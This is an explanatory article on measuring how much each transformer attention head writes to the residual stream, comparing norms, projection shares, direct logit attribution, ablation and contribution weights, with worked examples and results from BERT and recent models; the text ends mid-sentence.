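# Measuring how much each attention head writes to the residual stream

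## How an attention head writes to the residual stream, and three ways to measure it

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. Each layer adds something to these vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes that token more likely to come next.

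Part of what the layers add to the residual stream comes from attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers have tested many of their methods, has 144 heads, and large models have thousands. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to find out what algorithm a trained network has learned, cannot study thousands of heads one at a time, so they rank the heads and study the highest-ranked ones closely.

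To rank attention heads by how much they write to the residual stream, researchers commonly measure the length of the vector each head adds, the share of the total that this vector supplies, or the amount by which it raises the score of a chosen token. These measures can rank the same heads quite differently, even on the same model and sentence.

### The residual stream

A transformer starts by looking up an embedding, a learned vector, for each token. From there on it only adds. Each layer consists of an attention block, in which several heads run side by side, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Take one position, and let $x^{l}$ stand for its vector after layer $l$, $w^{l,h}$ for what head $h$ of that layer adds and $m^{l}$ for what the MLP adds. Then

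$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \sum_h w^{l,h} + m^{l}.$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel because the stream does no processing itself and a layer can affect later layers only through it. In the field's shorthand, a head "reads" the stream when one of its matrices multiplies it, and "writes" to the stream when the model adds the head's output to it.

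Applying the equation from the first layer to the last shows that the final vector is the sum of the embedding, every head's write, and every MLP's output. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, builds a check of this into each of its measuring tools, which add the recorded attention output to the recorded MLP output and compare the result with the change in the stream across that layer. The median relative error was about one part in ten million in 32-bit arithmetic. In lower precision the check fails even though the decomposition is correct, because subtracting one large vector from another that nearly equals it leaves mostly rounding error. This matters for anyone who measures small writes by subtraction, since many people run large models in 16 bits.

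The sum is exact, but it describes only a single run and does not show what the model would have done without a given head. Each write depends on earlier writes through nonlinear operations, so changing one vector in the sum would have changed many later ones.

### What one head adds

Before a head reads the stream, the model normalizes it by rescaling each position's vector to a standard size. The older method, layer normalization, also subtracts the average of the vector's entries. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) notes that RMSNorm has usually replaced layer normalization. RMSNorm only divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the normalized vector at position $j$.

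The head first has to settle where to look. It multiplies the vector at the current position $i$ by a query matrix and the vectors at all positions up to $i$ by a key matrix, giving queries $q_i$ and keys $k_j$, and compares them:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one. These are the attention weights. A weight $A_{ij}$ of 0.7 means that 70% of what the head collects at position $i$ comes from position $j$.

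What the head collects depends on two further matrices, the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues lay the computation out in steps. The head computes a value vector for each source position, $v_j = W_V \tilde{x}_j$. It averages these vectors using the attention weights, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Then it passes the average through the output matrix, and the result is the head's write:

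$$w_i = W_O\, r_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \tilde{x}_j .$$

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) still uses this formula for the heads of a 64-layer model that writes code, again setting normalization aside.

In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream has 768 entries and a head works with 64. The matrix $W_V$ maps the 768 numbers to 64 and $W_O$ maps those 64 back to 768, so everything a given head writes lies in a 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. Two heads can write to subspaces that share no direction.

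Program code, and the original description of the transformer, present the last step differently. There the layer stacks the vectors $r^1, \dots, r^H$ of all its heads into one long vector and multiplies this by one big output matrix, and it is not obvious that any part of the result belongs to a particular head. But cut the big matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^{1} & \cdots & W_O^{H} \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^{1} \\ \vdots \\ r^{H} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h} W_O^{h}\, r^{h}.$$

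Block $h$ multiplies only the entries from head $h$, so stacking the heads' outputs and then projecting them gives the same result as computing each head's write separately and adding the writes. Programmers prefer the stacked version because one big multiplication runs faster than a dozen small ones.

Biases need a little care. Some models, GPT-2 among them, add a constant vector after the output matrix, once per layer. This output bias belongs to no single head, and an honest accounting gives it a line of its own. A bias on the value vectors is another matter: since the attention weights sum to one, it passes through the average unchanged and adds the same fixed vector to that head's write on every input. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that Llama, PaLM and OLMo have no biases in their attention matrices,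 so for many newer models the question does not come up. (Some newer models do normalize the attention output before adding it, and there $w_i$ as defined above is not yet what reaches the stream.)

### Output norm

The simplest measure is the Euclidean length of the head's output, $\lVert w \rVert$, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If this length is close to zero, the head has added almost nothing at that position, whatever its attention weights are.

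Researchers do not all measure at the same point. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) measures the length of $r$, before the output matrix, and averages it over all tokens of the text. This is convenient because many programs expose $r$ and not $w$, but it does not give the length of the vector that enters the stream. Multiplying a head's $W_V$ by ten and dividing its $W_O$ by ten leaves $w$ and the model's behavior unchanged, but makes the norm of $r$ ten times larger. This problem does not affect comparisons of one head across different texts, because the matrices stay fixed, although the output matrix may still stretch some directions more than others. The norm after the output projection is safer for ranking different heads.

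A vector's length doesn't show its direction, so *Why bother with geometry?* (2023) reports two numbers for each term $w$ in a sum $x$. The norm ratio $\lVert w \rVert / \lVert x \rVert$ compares the term's length with the total's. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

### Projection share

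Multiply the norm ratio by the cosine and the result is the projection share:

$$\mathrm{share}(w) = \frac{w \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}\cos\theta .$$

Geometrically, one drops a perpendicular from the tip of the write onto the line through the total vector and measures how far along the total it lands. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) uses this measure on BERT, a text encoder that Google released in 2018, and shows that the shares of all terms add up to exactly one, which makes the measure attractive. The dot product distributes over addition, so summing $w \cdot x$ over all terms gives $x \cdot x = \lVert x \rVert^2$, and dividing by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ gives one.

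However, a write that points against the total has a negative share, and the remaining shares then sum to more than one. Some of the total also comes from terms that no head produces. In the BERT models, the feed-forward (MLP) term had a share of 0.4 or more in most layers, and the term that combines biases and normalization offsets made up as much as 23% of the output vector.

### Direct logit attribution

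Neither measure so far involves the model's output. For that one needs the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream into scores, or logits, one for each token. Token $t$ has its own vector $u_t$ in this matrix, and its logit is the dot product of $u_t$ with the normalized final stream. With RMSNorm, the normalization multiplies each entry by a learned gain and divides everything by one number $s$, the root mean square of the stream. The gains are fixed, so one can fold them into $u_t$ once and for all. What is left is $u_t \cdot x^{L} / s$, and since $x^{L}$ is a sum, so is the logit. Head $h$'s term in it is

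$$\mathrm{DLA}_h(t) = \frac{u_t \cdot w^{h}}{s}.$$

This is direct logit attribution (DLA). The number $s$ is the frozen scale, which the researcher saves from the original run and treats as a constant. Older models with layer normalization also subtract a mean, but Elhage and colleagues observe that this is a fixed linear step, so one can fold it in too.

Their work includes an early form of the measure, called the "logit effect". They printed it beside the text for an induction head, a head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of whatever followed it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) derives DLA from the logit lens, a technique that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the whole stream partway through the model, to see what the prediction would be if computation stopped there. DLA applies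 the unembedding to one component's write. Since a head's write is a sum over source positions, one can also divide its DLA among the tokens it attended to. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) does this to compare the influence of two stretches of a prompt.

That work omits normalization, as does *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), which states that the result is an approximation. On the RMSNorm models in that study (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3), the omitted step acts much like a single rescaling at each generated token. If it were exactly that, including it would not change the order of the heads at one token, because every head's score would have the same divisor. Comparisons between tokens or between prompts are less reliable, because $s$ changes from one to the next. With $s$ frozen, the attributions add up to the logit exactly.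 But $s$ depends on every write, so removing one write would change the divisor for all the others, and a head's DLA is therefore only an estimate of the effect of removing that head.

Researchers often apply DLA to the difference between two logits, such as those of a right answer and a plausible wrong one. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) justifies this by noting that the difference between two logits equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because each log-probability is the token's logit minus a quantity that is the same for all tokens. A single logit has no fixed meaning, because adding five to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

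### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the stream has only two entries. The embedding is (1, 2), and three heads add (0, 6), (2, 0) and (1, −5). There are no MLPs and, to keep the arithmetic simple, no normalization. The total is (4, 3), which has length 5. The token of interest has the unembedding vector (1, 0), so its logit is the first entry of the total, 4.

| Component | Write | Norm | Projection share | Logit contribution |
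|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Head A | (0, 6) | 6 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Head B | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Head C | (1, −5) | 5.1 | −0.44 | 1 |

For example, head C's dot product with the total is 1 × 4 + (−5) × 3 = −11. Dividing this by 25, the squared length of the total, gives head C's share, −0.44.

The heads rank A, C, B by norm; A, B, C by projection share; and B, C, A by contribution to the logit. Head A writes the longest vector and supplies most of the total, but it adds nothing to this token's logit. Head C's vector is nearly as long but points mostly the other way. Head B writes the shortest vector but contributes half the logit. The rankings differ because the norm measures how much a head adds, the projection share measures how far it moves the stream toward its final state, and the logit contribution measures how much it favours one token.

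The order also depends on choices within each measure. Ranking by the absolute value of the share puts C above B, which gives the same order as the norm. For DLA, we can instead measure how much each head favours the original token over a second token, whose unembedding vector is (0, 1). The relevant direction is then (1, −1), and the contributions are −6 for A, 2 for B and 6 for C. Head C's contribution was modest for the original token alone but is now the largest positive one, while A, which had no effect, now favours the second token.

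Nor is there only one way to define a share. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, take over a measure called ALTI, which goes by distance. For a term $z$ in a total $r$ it computes $\lVert r \rVert_1 - \lVert z - r \rVert_1$, where the subscript means adding up absolute values, sets negative results to zero and rescales so that everything sums to one. In the example the embedding gets 0.6, head B gets 0.4, and heads A and C both get nothing. So A, with a projection share of 0.72, has an ALTI share of zero, because (0, 6) overshoots so far that it lies no closer to the total than the origin does. (Distances of this sort also change if one rotates the axes, which norms and dot products do not, and Elhage and colleagues argue that the axes of the residual stream have no special meaning.)

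In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with two heads, eight stream dimensions and no MLP or normalization. The input contains two names, then one of them again, and the model has to produce the name that occurred only once. It learned to do this correctly on all 60 possible sequences. Because the model has no normalization, projecting each head's write onto the directions of the names gives that head's exact contribution to the result. The first head's write was closest to the sum of the right and wrong names' directions, and the second head's was closest to their difference.

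The first head looks almost useless when measured by the logit difference between the two names, because it raises both about equally. But raising both is useful, since the vocabulary has six names and the model has to lift the two in the sequence above the other four. When Adhikari trained a model with a single head, it gave each of the two names a probability of about one half and could not improve on that. Adhikari notes that the heads in the two-head model do not completely divide these roles, because the second head also writes somewhat along the sum and toward the right name.

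### Taking a head out

Norm, share and DLA all describe a vector that the model added. To learn what would have happened without that vector, researchers have to intervene, which they can do in more than one place.

Researchers can subtract the head's write from the final residual stream only, recompute the last normalization, and measure how the logits change. Every other component's output stays the same, so this change is the head's direct effect. Direct logit attribution (DLA) estimates it with little compute. Researchers can also change the write at the layer where it occurs and rerun all later layers on the altered stream, which gives the total effect. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, and it reaches the output through later heads and MLPs.

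To show the difference in the two-dimensional example, we also need to assume that head C is in a later layer than A and that the size of its write is proportional to how much of A's write is in the stream. Subtracting A from the final stream leaves the logit at 4, so A's direct effect is zero. Removing A at the point where it writes also reduces C's write to zero, so the total becomes (3, 2) and the logit drops to 3. Head A therefore has a total effect of 1, all of it indirect, which its DLA doesn't show.

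In 2021, Elhage and colleagues separated such paths in a two-layer model without MLPs. They recorded the model's attention weights, then reran it with those weights fixed and the heads' outputs kept out of the residual stream. In each further run, they put back the outputs saved from the previous run, which allowed paths through one more head. Paths through two heads in a row improved the predictions only slightly. But fixing the attention weights excludes indirect effects in which an early head changes where a later head attends. The induction heads in the same model depend on such an effect. An earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction heads need these marks to attend to the right tokens.

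Ablation means removing a head's output, and its effect depends on what replaces that output. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. Suppose that head A writes (0, 6) on half of all inputs and (0, 0) on the other half, and keep the assumption about C. On an input where A is active, zero ablation lowers the logit by 1. Mean ablation puts in (0, 3), C shrinks by half, and the logit falls by 0.5. Resample ablation lowers the logit by 1 or leaves it unchanged, depending on the input it draws. Now suppose that A writes (0, 6) on every input. Zero ablation still lowers the logit by 1, while mean and resample ablation leave it unchanged because A's write never varies and so carries no information about the text. The model may still depend on that constant write. Mean ablation can also put in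 a vector that the head never writes, such as (0, 3) in the first example, and zero ablation may produce a stream unlike any the later layers received in training.

Recent work uses both of the simpler kinds of ablation, zero and mean. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* zeroes single heads to test conclusions drawn from their norms. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses DLA and mean ablation on a model that places digits in a grid. According to DLA, a head that attends to one group of columns lowers a digit's score throughout any column that already contains that digit and slightly raises its score in the group's other columns. Mean ablation then tests whether removing such heads affects the moves they are supposed to suppress more than it affects control moves.

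Activation patching is resampling with a deliberately chosen donor. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, saves some internal vectors, and puts them into a run on a destination prompt that differs in a known way. If the output moves toward the one that fits the source prompt, the patched vectors carried the information that differs. Sen Sharma and colleagues patch a head's write, which changes what it adds to the residual stream, its query, which changes which keys it matches, or its keys and values, which changes the content it can match and retrieve. By patching writes between prompts in different programming languages, they found 122 heads in a 64-layer model that carry the operation the model is about to program, such as a test for palindromes.

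They then tried knocking those heads out, and the outcome depended on the direction of the test. With the 122 heads left alone and all others from layer 20 upward blind to the task description, the model could still mostly do the next step. With the 122 heads blind and the others left alone, it could also mostly do it. Performance fell sharply only when they blinded a wider set of 250. So a head can carry a piece of information, and be enough for the job together with its fellows, without being necessary. (Their ablation was none of the standard kinds. They restricted the heads' attention to the first token, which leaves in place whatever those heads write when they attend there.)

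Bouger and colleagues compared three measures on a 12-layer classifier that flags prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack a language model. They picked six heads by logit projection (the projection of each write onto the classifier's decision), six by ALTI contribution and six by a combined score that multiplies the two, then ablated each set on 30,000 prompts, a third of them attacks. They did this once with the heads that dominate correctly detected attacks and once with the heads that dominate correctly passed benign prompts. In the first case, ablating the heads chosen by the combined score made the classifier miss 257 more attacks, compared with 161 for the logit projection and 117 for the contribution. In the second case, ablating the heads chosen by logit projection made it miss 273 more attacks, compared with 138 and 130 for the other two sets. But the heads in the second case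 should have mattered for benign prompts, and on those prompts the classifier lost only 9 correct decisions when the combined-score heads were ablated and *gained* 47 when the logit-projection heads were.

Bouger and colleagues take the results as support for combining the two measures. The first case supports this, but the second hardly does. All the effects are small, at most 0.015 on the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1). The comparison also doesn't include a set of six random heads, so it doesn't show how much damage any six would do.

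## BERT's separator tokens: high attention weight, small contribution

Attention weights are easier to get than any of these measures because every head already computes them, and in the years after BERT came out, many researchers took them to show which tokens mattered to a head. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured the attention weights in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each passage consisted of two paragraphs, with a separator token after each one. In layers 6 to 10, the two separators together received more than half of the attention. Most passages were 128 tokens long, so the separators would have received only about 1/64 if heads had spread their attention evenly.

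Clark and colleagues speculated that attending to a separator is a "no-op", which a head falls back on when its function does not apply at that position. For example, one head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, but at words that are not nouns it mostly attends to a separator. To test this explanation, they computed how much the model's prediction error would change if each attention weight changed slightly. From layer 5 onward, changing the weights on separators would change the error very little. Another possible explanation, that separators collect information about the whole passage for other heads to use, is unlikely because heads would then attend broadly from a separator's position. Instead, they put more than 90% of their attention there on the separators themselves.

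### The length of the weighted vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that the weight is only one of two factors. The other is the transformed vector $f_j$ that it multiplies in the head's write:

$$w_i = \sum_j A_{ij} f_j, \qquad f_j = W_O\,(W_V x_j + b_V).$$

(BERT's heads attend in both directions, so the sum runs over the whole passage. BERT also normalizes after each addition to the stream rather than before each read, so $x_j$ is already normalized.) What token $j$ adds to the write is the vector $A_{ij} f_j$, whose length is

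$$\lVert A_{ij} f_j \rVert = A_{ij}\,\lVert f_j \rVert .$$

A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5, over five times as long. Kobayashi and colleagues call measuring this weighted length "norm-based analysis". A short $f_j$ would also explain the gradients that Clark and colleagues found, because the derivative of $w_i$ with respect to $A_{ij}$ is $f_j$, so a small change in the weight would hardly change $w_i$.

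The 2020 measure gives a number for each source token, whereas the output norm gives one number for the whole head. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* uses the output norm and cites the 2020 work as its motivation. Because $f_j$ includes the output matrix, the 2020 measure avoids the scaling problem of norms taken before that matrix.

If all the transformed vectors in a head had the same length, the attention weights would rank the tokens correctly. Kobayashi and colleagues measured how much the lengths varied on 992 of the Wikipedia passages, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). The coefficient averaged 0.22 over BERT-base's heads, so a typical vector was about a fifth longer or shorter than the average for its head. Most of this spread came from the transformation, since the coefficient for the input vectors $x_j$ was only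 0.12.

Vector lengths had a spread of only a fifth, far less than that of attention weights, but the spread matters because length was correlated with weight. For separators, the rank correlation between the two was −0.69, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orderings. So where heads gave separators large weights, the separators' vectors tended to be short, which limited their contribution. The correlation was −0.34 for the token that opens every passage, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for everything else. (An appendix describes these as correlations with the *weighted* length, but the table of results and the argument both concern the unweighted one.) Measured by weighted length, the separators' contributions were generally small, which supports the no-op explanation.

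Kobayashi and colleagues then asked whether BERT treats common words in general this way. They ranked words from most to least common and compared the ranks with vector length and attention weight, both averaged over all heads. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors (correlation 0.75) but did not receive more attention (0.06). Special tokens and punctuation account for some of the contrast, because without them the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

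### A test against word alignments

None of this shows that longer vectors are more important. That is easier to test on a task where people know which source token a head should use. In translation, human annotators have paired English words with the German words they translate for a set of sentences. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English transformer with six encoder layers, six decoder layers, and four heads per layer. For each English word, they picked the German word with either the largest attention weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared these pairs with the annotators' pairs.

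It is not obvious whether a head's attention should match the English word the model is producing or the previous one, which it has just read, so both were tested. The table gives the alignment error rate in percent (lower is better), averaged over five training runs.

| Rule for choosing the German word | Matched with the word being produced | Matched with the word just read |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weight, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
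| Longest vector, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| Longest vector, layer with the highest average norm | 83.0 | 25.0 |
| Longest vector, head with the highest average norm | 87.1 | 35.5 |

Vector length did better than attention weight in both settings, mainly because the token that ends the German sentence received high weights but had short vectors. The best result, 25.0, is between those of two older word-alignment programs, fast_align (28.4) and GIZA++ (21.0).

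The last two rows are more relevant to ranking heads. In the right-hand column, picking the layer with the highest average norm gave the best layer's result without using the annotators' answers. Picking the head with the highest average norm also worked in four of the five runs, with error rates between 23.6 and 25.7, but the fifth had an error rate of 77.5. In the left-hand column, the same rule gave much worse results than the best layer. Kobayashi and colleagues don't explain the contrast. A layer's average norm doesn't depend on which English word one matches, so the rule picks the same layer in both columns. That layer seems to find the translation of the word just read, so it would score badly on the next word. A high norm can therefore help identify a useful layer, but it doesn't show what the layer does.

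### How much attention adds to what is already there

A head's write joins a vector that is already in the residual stream, and that vector may be much longer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to cover this. In BERT, the output of an attention block is the layer normalization of the attention output plus the original vector $x_i$. They showed that one can split this output exactly into a sum of terms. If $y = \sum_k y_k$ is the vector before normalization, then

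$$\mathrm{LN}(y) = \sum_k \frac{y_k - m(y_k)}{s(y)} \odot \gamma + \beta,$$

where $m$ is the mean of a vector's entries, $s(y)$ is the standard deviation of the entries of the whole sum, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The scale $s(y)$ is frozen here, as in direct logit attribution.

They then sorted the terms into two groups. One holds everything that attention brought from other tokens, and its sum is $c_i$. The other holds what came from the token itself, whether through attention or because the model kept the original vector, and its sum is $p_i$. The mixing ratio is

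$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}.$$

In BERT-base, the average ratio, meaning the share that came from other tokens, was 18.8%. It would have been 97.1% based on attention weights alone and 85.2% based on the 2020 measure, which covers only the attention output. Including the original vector lowered it to 22.3%, and also including normalization lowered it to 18.8%. Abnar and Zuidema had assumed in 2020 that attention and the original vector count equally, which would give 48.6%. RoBERTa-base, a similar model, had a ratio of 16.2%.

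Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons why the attention output is so short. The value and output matrices of BERT-base shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length, by their rough estimate, and heads put much of their weight on tokens whose vectors are already short. The learned scaling $\gamma$ in normalization then shrinks the attention part further. Smaller BERT models, whose matrices lengthen vectors, have higher mixing ratios (37% in BERT-tiny, compared with 15% in BERT-large). In the middle and later layers of BERT-base, the ratio was 19–30% at masked positions, where the model must use context to predict a hidden word, compared with 15–20% overall.

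Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the low ratio may explain why other researchers could discard many learned attention patterns without much harm. Attention can still matter in these models when the ratio is low, because a short vector can carry the one fact that decides the answer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested the measures on sentences where a single word decides the grammar. In "Kristen has fixed this chair", for example, the name decides between "has" and "have". With the verb masked, BERT chose correctly 96% of the time, so it must have used the deciding word. The paper then checked how high each measure scored that word.

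Raw attention weights did worse than random numbers. The 2020 measure did much better, but the 2021 extension made it look as if BERT could not use the deciding word at all. This is partly because the test rescales the scores in each sentence to sum to one, so when the masked position's own vector gets most of the total, little remains for any other word. The 2021 scores are a fair description of where the vector length comes from, but they are misleading about what the model uses. Value zeroing, the measure that did best, is closer to an ablation. It sets one token's value vectors to zero in all heads of a layer, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and measures how much the direction of the layer's output changes.

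### When vectors cancel

Another problem with norms is that the norms of the parts don't add up to the norm of the sum. The vectors (3, 1) and (−3, 1) each have a length of about 3.2, but their sum, (0, 2), has a length of only 2 because their first entries cancel. You can't detect this cancellation from the two norms alone.

By the triangle inequality, a sum of vectors is never longer than the lengths of its parts added together. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, uses this to argue that a head changes its input very little when it attends mostly to tokens with short value vectors. Cancellation between vectors therefore doesn't undermine the finding about BERT's separators, whose weighted vectors are short. But long vectors can cancel to leave a short sum, so one can't conclude from a few long weighted vectors that a head writes a long vector, or from a few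 heads with long writes that their layer does.

A vector's norm still tells us how far the total moves if we remove that vector alone. Removing (3, 1) moves the total from (0, 2) to (−3, 1), a distance of 3.2, which is the norm of (3, 1). But removing both vectors moves the total by 2, while their norms add up to 6.3. Adding norms or comparing them as shares is therefore misleading.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected that norms ignore direction and that squaring the entries lets a few unusually large ones dominate. Their alternative is ALTI, the distance-based measure that Bouger and colleagues later applied to heads. To test the first objection separately, they ran a version of ALTI with Euclidean distance, which squares entries as the norm does. They used each measure to pick the most important words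 in a text, deleted those words, and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer fell. For BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.30 with distances and 0.13 with norms. The fall was also larger with distances in the other eleven combinations of model and dataset.

However, both vectors above lie farther from their total than the origin does, so ALTI gives each a score of zero and can't rescale them. It also can't distinguish an irrelevant vector from one that opposes the total, because it sets all negative results to zero.

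### Contribution weights

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use the projection share instead, and apply it to each source token. Within one head, the contribution of token $j$ is

$$\frac{A_{ij} f_j \cdot w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert^2},$$

with the head's write as the total. Across heads, they project onto $o_i$, the sum of the writes of all heads in the layer:

$$c^{h}_{ij} = \frac{A^{h}_{ij} f^{h}_j \cdot o_i}{\lVert o_i \rVert^2}.$$

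These numbers sum to one across all tokens and heads. The sum of one head's terms is that head's projection share of the layer's attention output, so this version can be used to rank heads. The two versions can have opposite signs. If a head's write has a negative projection onto the layer's total, a token that supplies most of that write has a large positive contribution within the head and a negative one across heads.

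In the example with two vectors, (3, 1) and (−3, 1) each get a share of one half. Each does supply half of their sum, (0, 2), but the shares don't show that the first entries cancel.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone write the contribution as a product of three factors:

$$c^{h}_{ij} = A^{h}_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert f^{h}_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the token's vector and the total. Attention weights give the first factor and norm-based analysis adds the second. To find out how much the third matters, they fitted contributions in Llama-3.1-8B to each combination of factors. For all tokens but the first, attention weights explained 45% of the variance in contributions. Multiplying the weights by relative length raised this to 58%, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83%. So direction accounts for more of the differences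 than length does. This is still a fact about their own measure, since the contribution is by definition the product of all three factors, and it doesn't show that the model depends on the tokens with high contributions.

Their deletion experiments are better evidence for that. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They scored each token in each head by its average contribution to later positions, ignoring the sign. Then they set the vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If the score is a good measure, removing these tokens should do the most damage, and removing the lowest-scoring tokens, which they also tested, should do the least.

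On a set of school mathematics problems, contribution weights did best for every model at every removal rate. Raw attention weights did worst, multiplying them by vector length helped, and taking direction into account helped most. The ranking was much the same on web text, except that it differed somewhat for DeepSeek-7B when high-scoring tokens were removed.

For these results, Cunningham and Muça Cirone did not remove attention sinks, which they identified by comparing each token's vector with the first token's. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse at once, while deleting those with the highest contribution weights did gradual damage. They count this against attention weights, arguing that sinks carry no meaning. But under the test's own rule, a measure does well if removing its top tokens does great damage,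 so attention weights won. Contribution weights are better at finding the words whose content a head passes on, but worse at finding every token the model can't do without.

Cancellation may partly explain the small contribution. Recent language models often attend heavily to the first token, whose value vectors are close to zero, a pattern that resembles BERT's separators. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B these vectors also tend to point away from those of later tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the later tokens' vectors had a cosine of about 0.2 with each other. Attending to the first token therefore reduces the weight on other tokens and also subtracts a little of what they add.

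As an exaggerated example, suppose the other tokens' vectors average (2, 0) and the first token's vector is (−0.5, 0). With a weight of 0.8 on the first token, the head writes nothing, because 0.2 × 2 cancels 0.8 × 0.5. With a weight of 1, it writes (−0.5, 0). In the model too, some heads wrote their shortest vectors when the first token's weight was well below 1. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone scaled down the first token's value vectors in layers 2 to 30, predictions got steadily worse, so these vectors affect predictions despite being short. Kobayashi and colleagues measured only lengths in BERT, so their results don't show whether its separators' vectors also partly cancel those of other tokens.

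Projection can mislead too, because it can understate a head's effect on later layers. Suppose one head writes (1, 0) and the other heads in its layer together write (0, 10). The total is (1, 10), and the first head's share is 1/101, or about 1%, although its write is a tenth as long as the others' combined write. If a head in a later layer reads only the first entry, everything it reads from this layer comes from the head with the 1% share.

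A head's share can even be zero when its write still matters. If one head writes (1, 1) and the others write (1, −3), the total is (2, −2), which is at right angles to the first head's write. The first head's share is therefore zero and the others' is one. But a later head that reads the first entry gets 2, half of which came from the first head. Later heads read the stream through their own matrices, which may pick out any direction, so there is no particular reason to expect them to use the direction of one layer's total.

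## Heads that attend to the first token and write almost nothing

A head's softmax weights sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token matches its query. If it spread its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to, it would write the average of their contributions, which is usually not zero. The head can avoid this by putting its weight on a token with a very short value vector, as BERT's heads do with separator tokens. In most models that generate text, this token, called the attention sink, is the first token, which every later position can attend to.

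Suppose that, for some query, 100 ordinary tokens have a score of 0 and the first token has a score of 8. Softmax gives the first token a weight of $e^8/(e^8+100)$, or about 0.97. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head writes only 3% of the average of the other tokens' value vectors. If one of the ordinary tokens has a score of 12 instead, it gets 98% of the weight, and the head writes almost all of its value vector. So the head writes little unless another token's score is close to the first token's or higher.

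### Active and dormant heads

The same head can therefore write almost nothing at one token and much more at the next. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call it dormant in the first case and active in the second. To study how this arises, they trained small transformers on artificial text in which they knew where a head was needed. Each text begins with a start token. After most characters, the next one is random, with frequencies taken from Shakespeare. But after a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character is a copy of the one just before that "t", "e" or space.

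A model with one head and one MLP learned to use the head for copying and the MLP for its other predictions. At the three trigger characters, where the model had to copy the preceding character, the head attended to that character. Everywhere else it attended mostly to the start token, which had the shortest value vector. Zeroing the head's output ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

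Guo and colleagues then analyzed a simplified version of this model, in which the head writes directly to the logits. At a character that is not a trigger, let $\alpha$ be the start token's attention score and $\beta$ its value vector. The other $M$ tokens have a score of zero, and their value vectors add up to $B$. The head writes

$$w = \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + B}{e^{\alpha} + M}.$$

The MLP already predicts the next character as well as possible, so the best write is one that leaves the probabilities unchanged. If $\beta$ is small and has the same number in every entry, training raises $\alpha$, because this dilutes $B$. If $\alpha$ is large, training shrinks $\beta$. Each change favours the other, and Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. It can stop when

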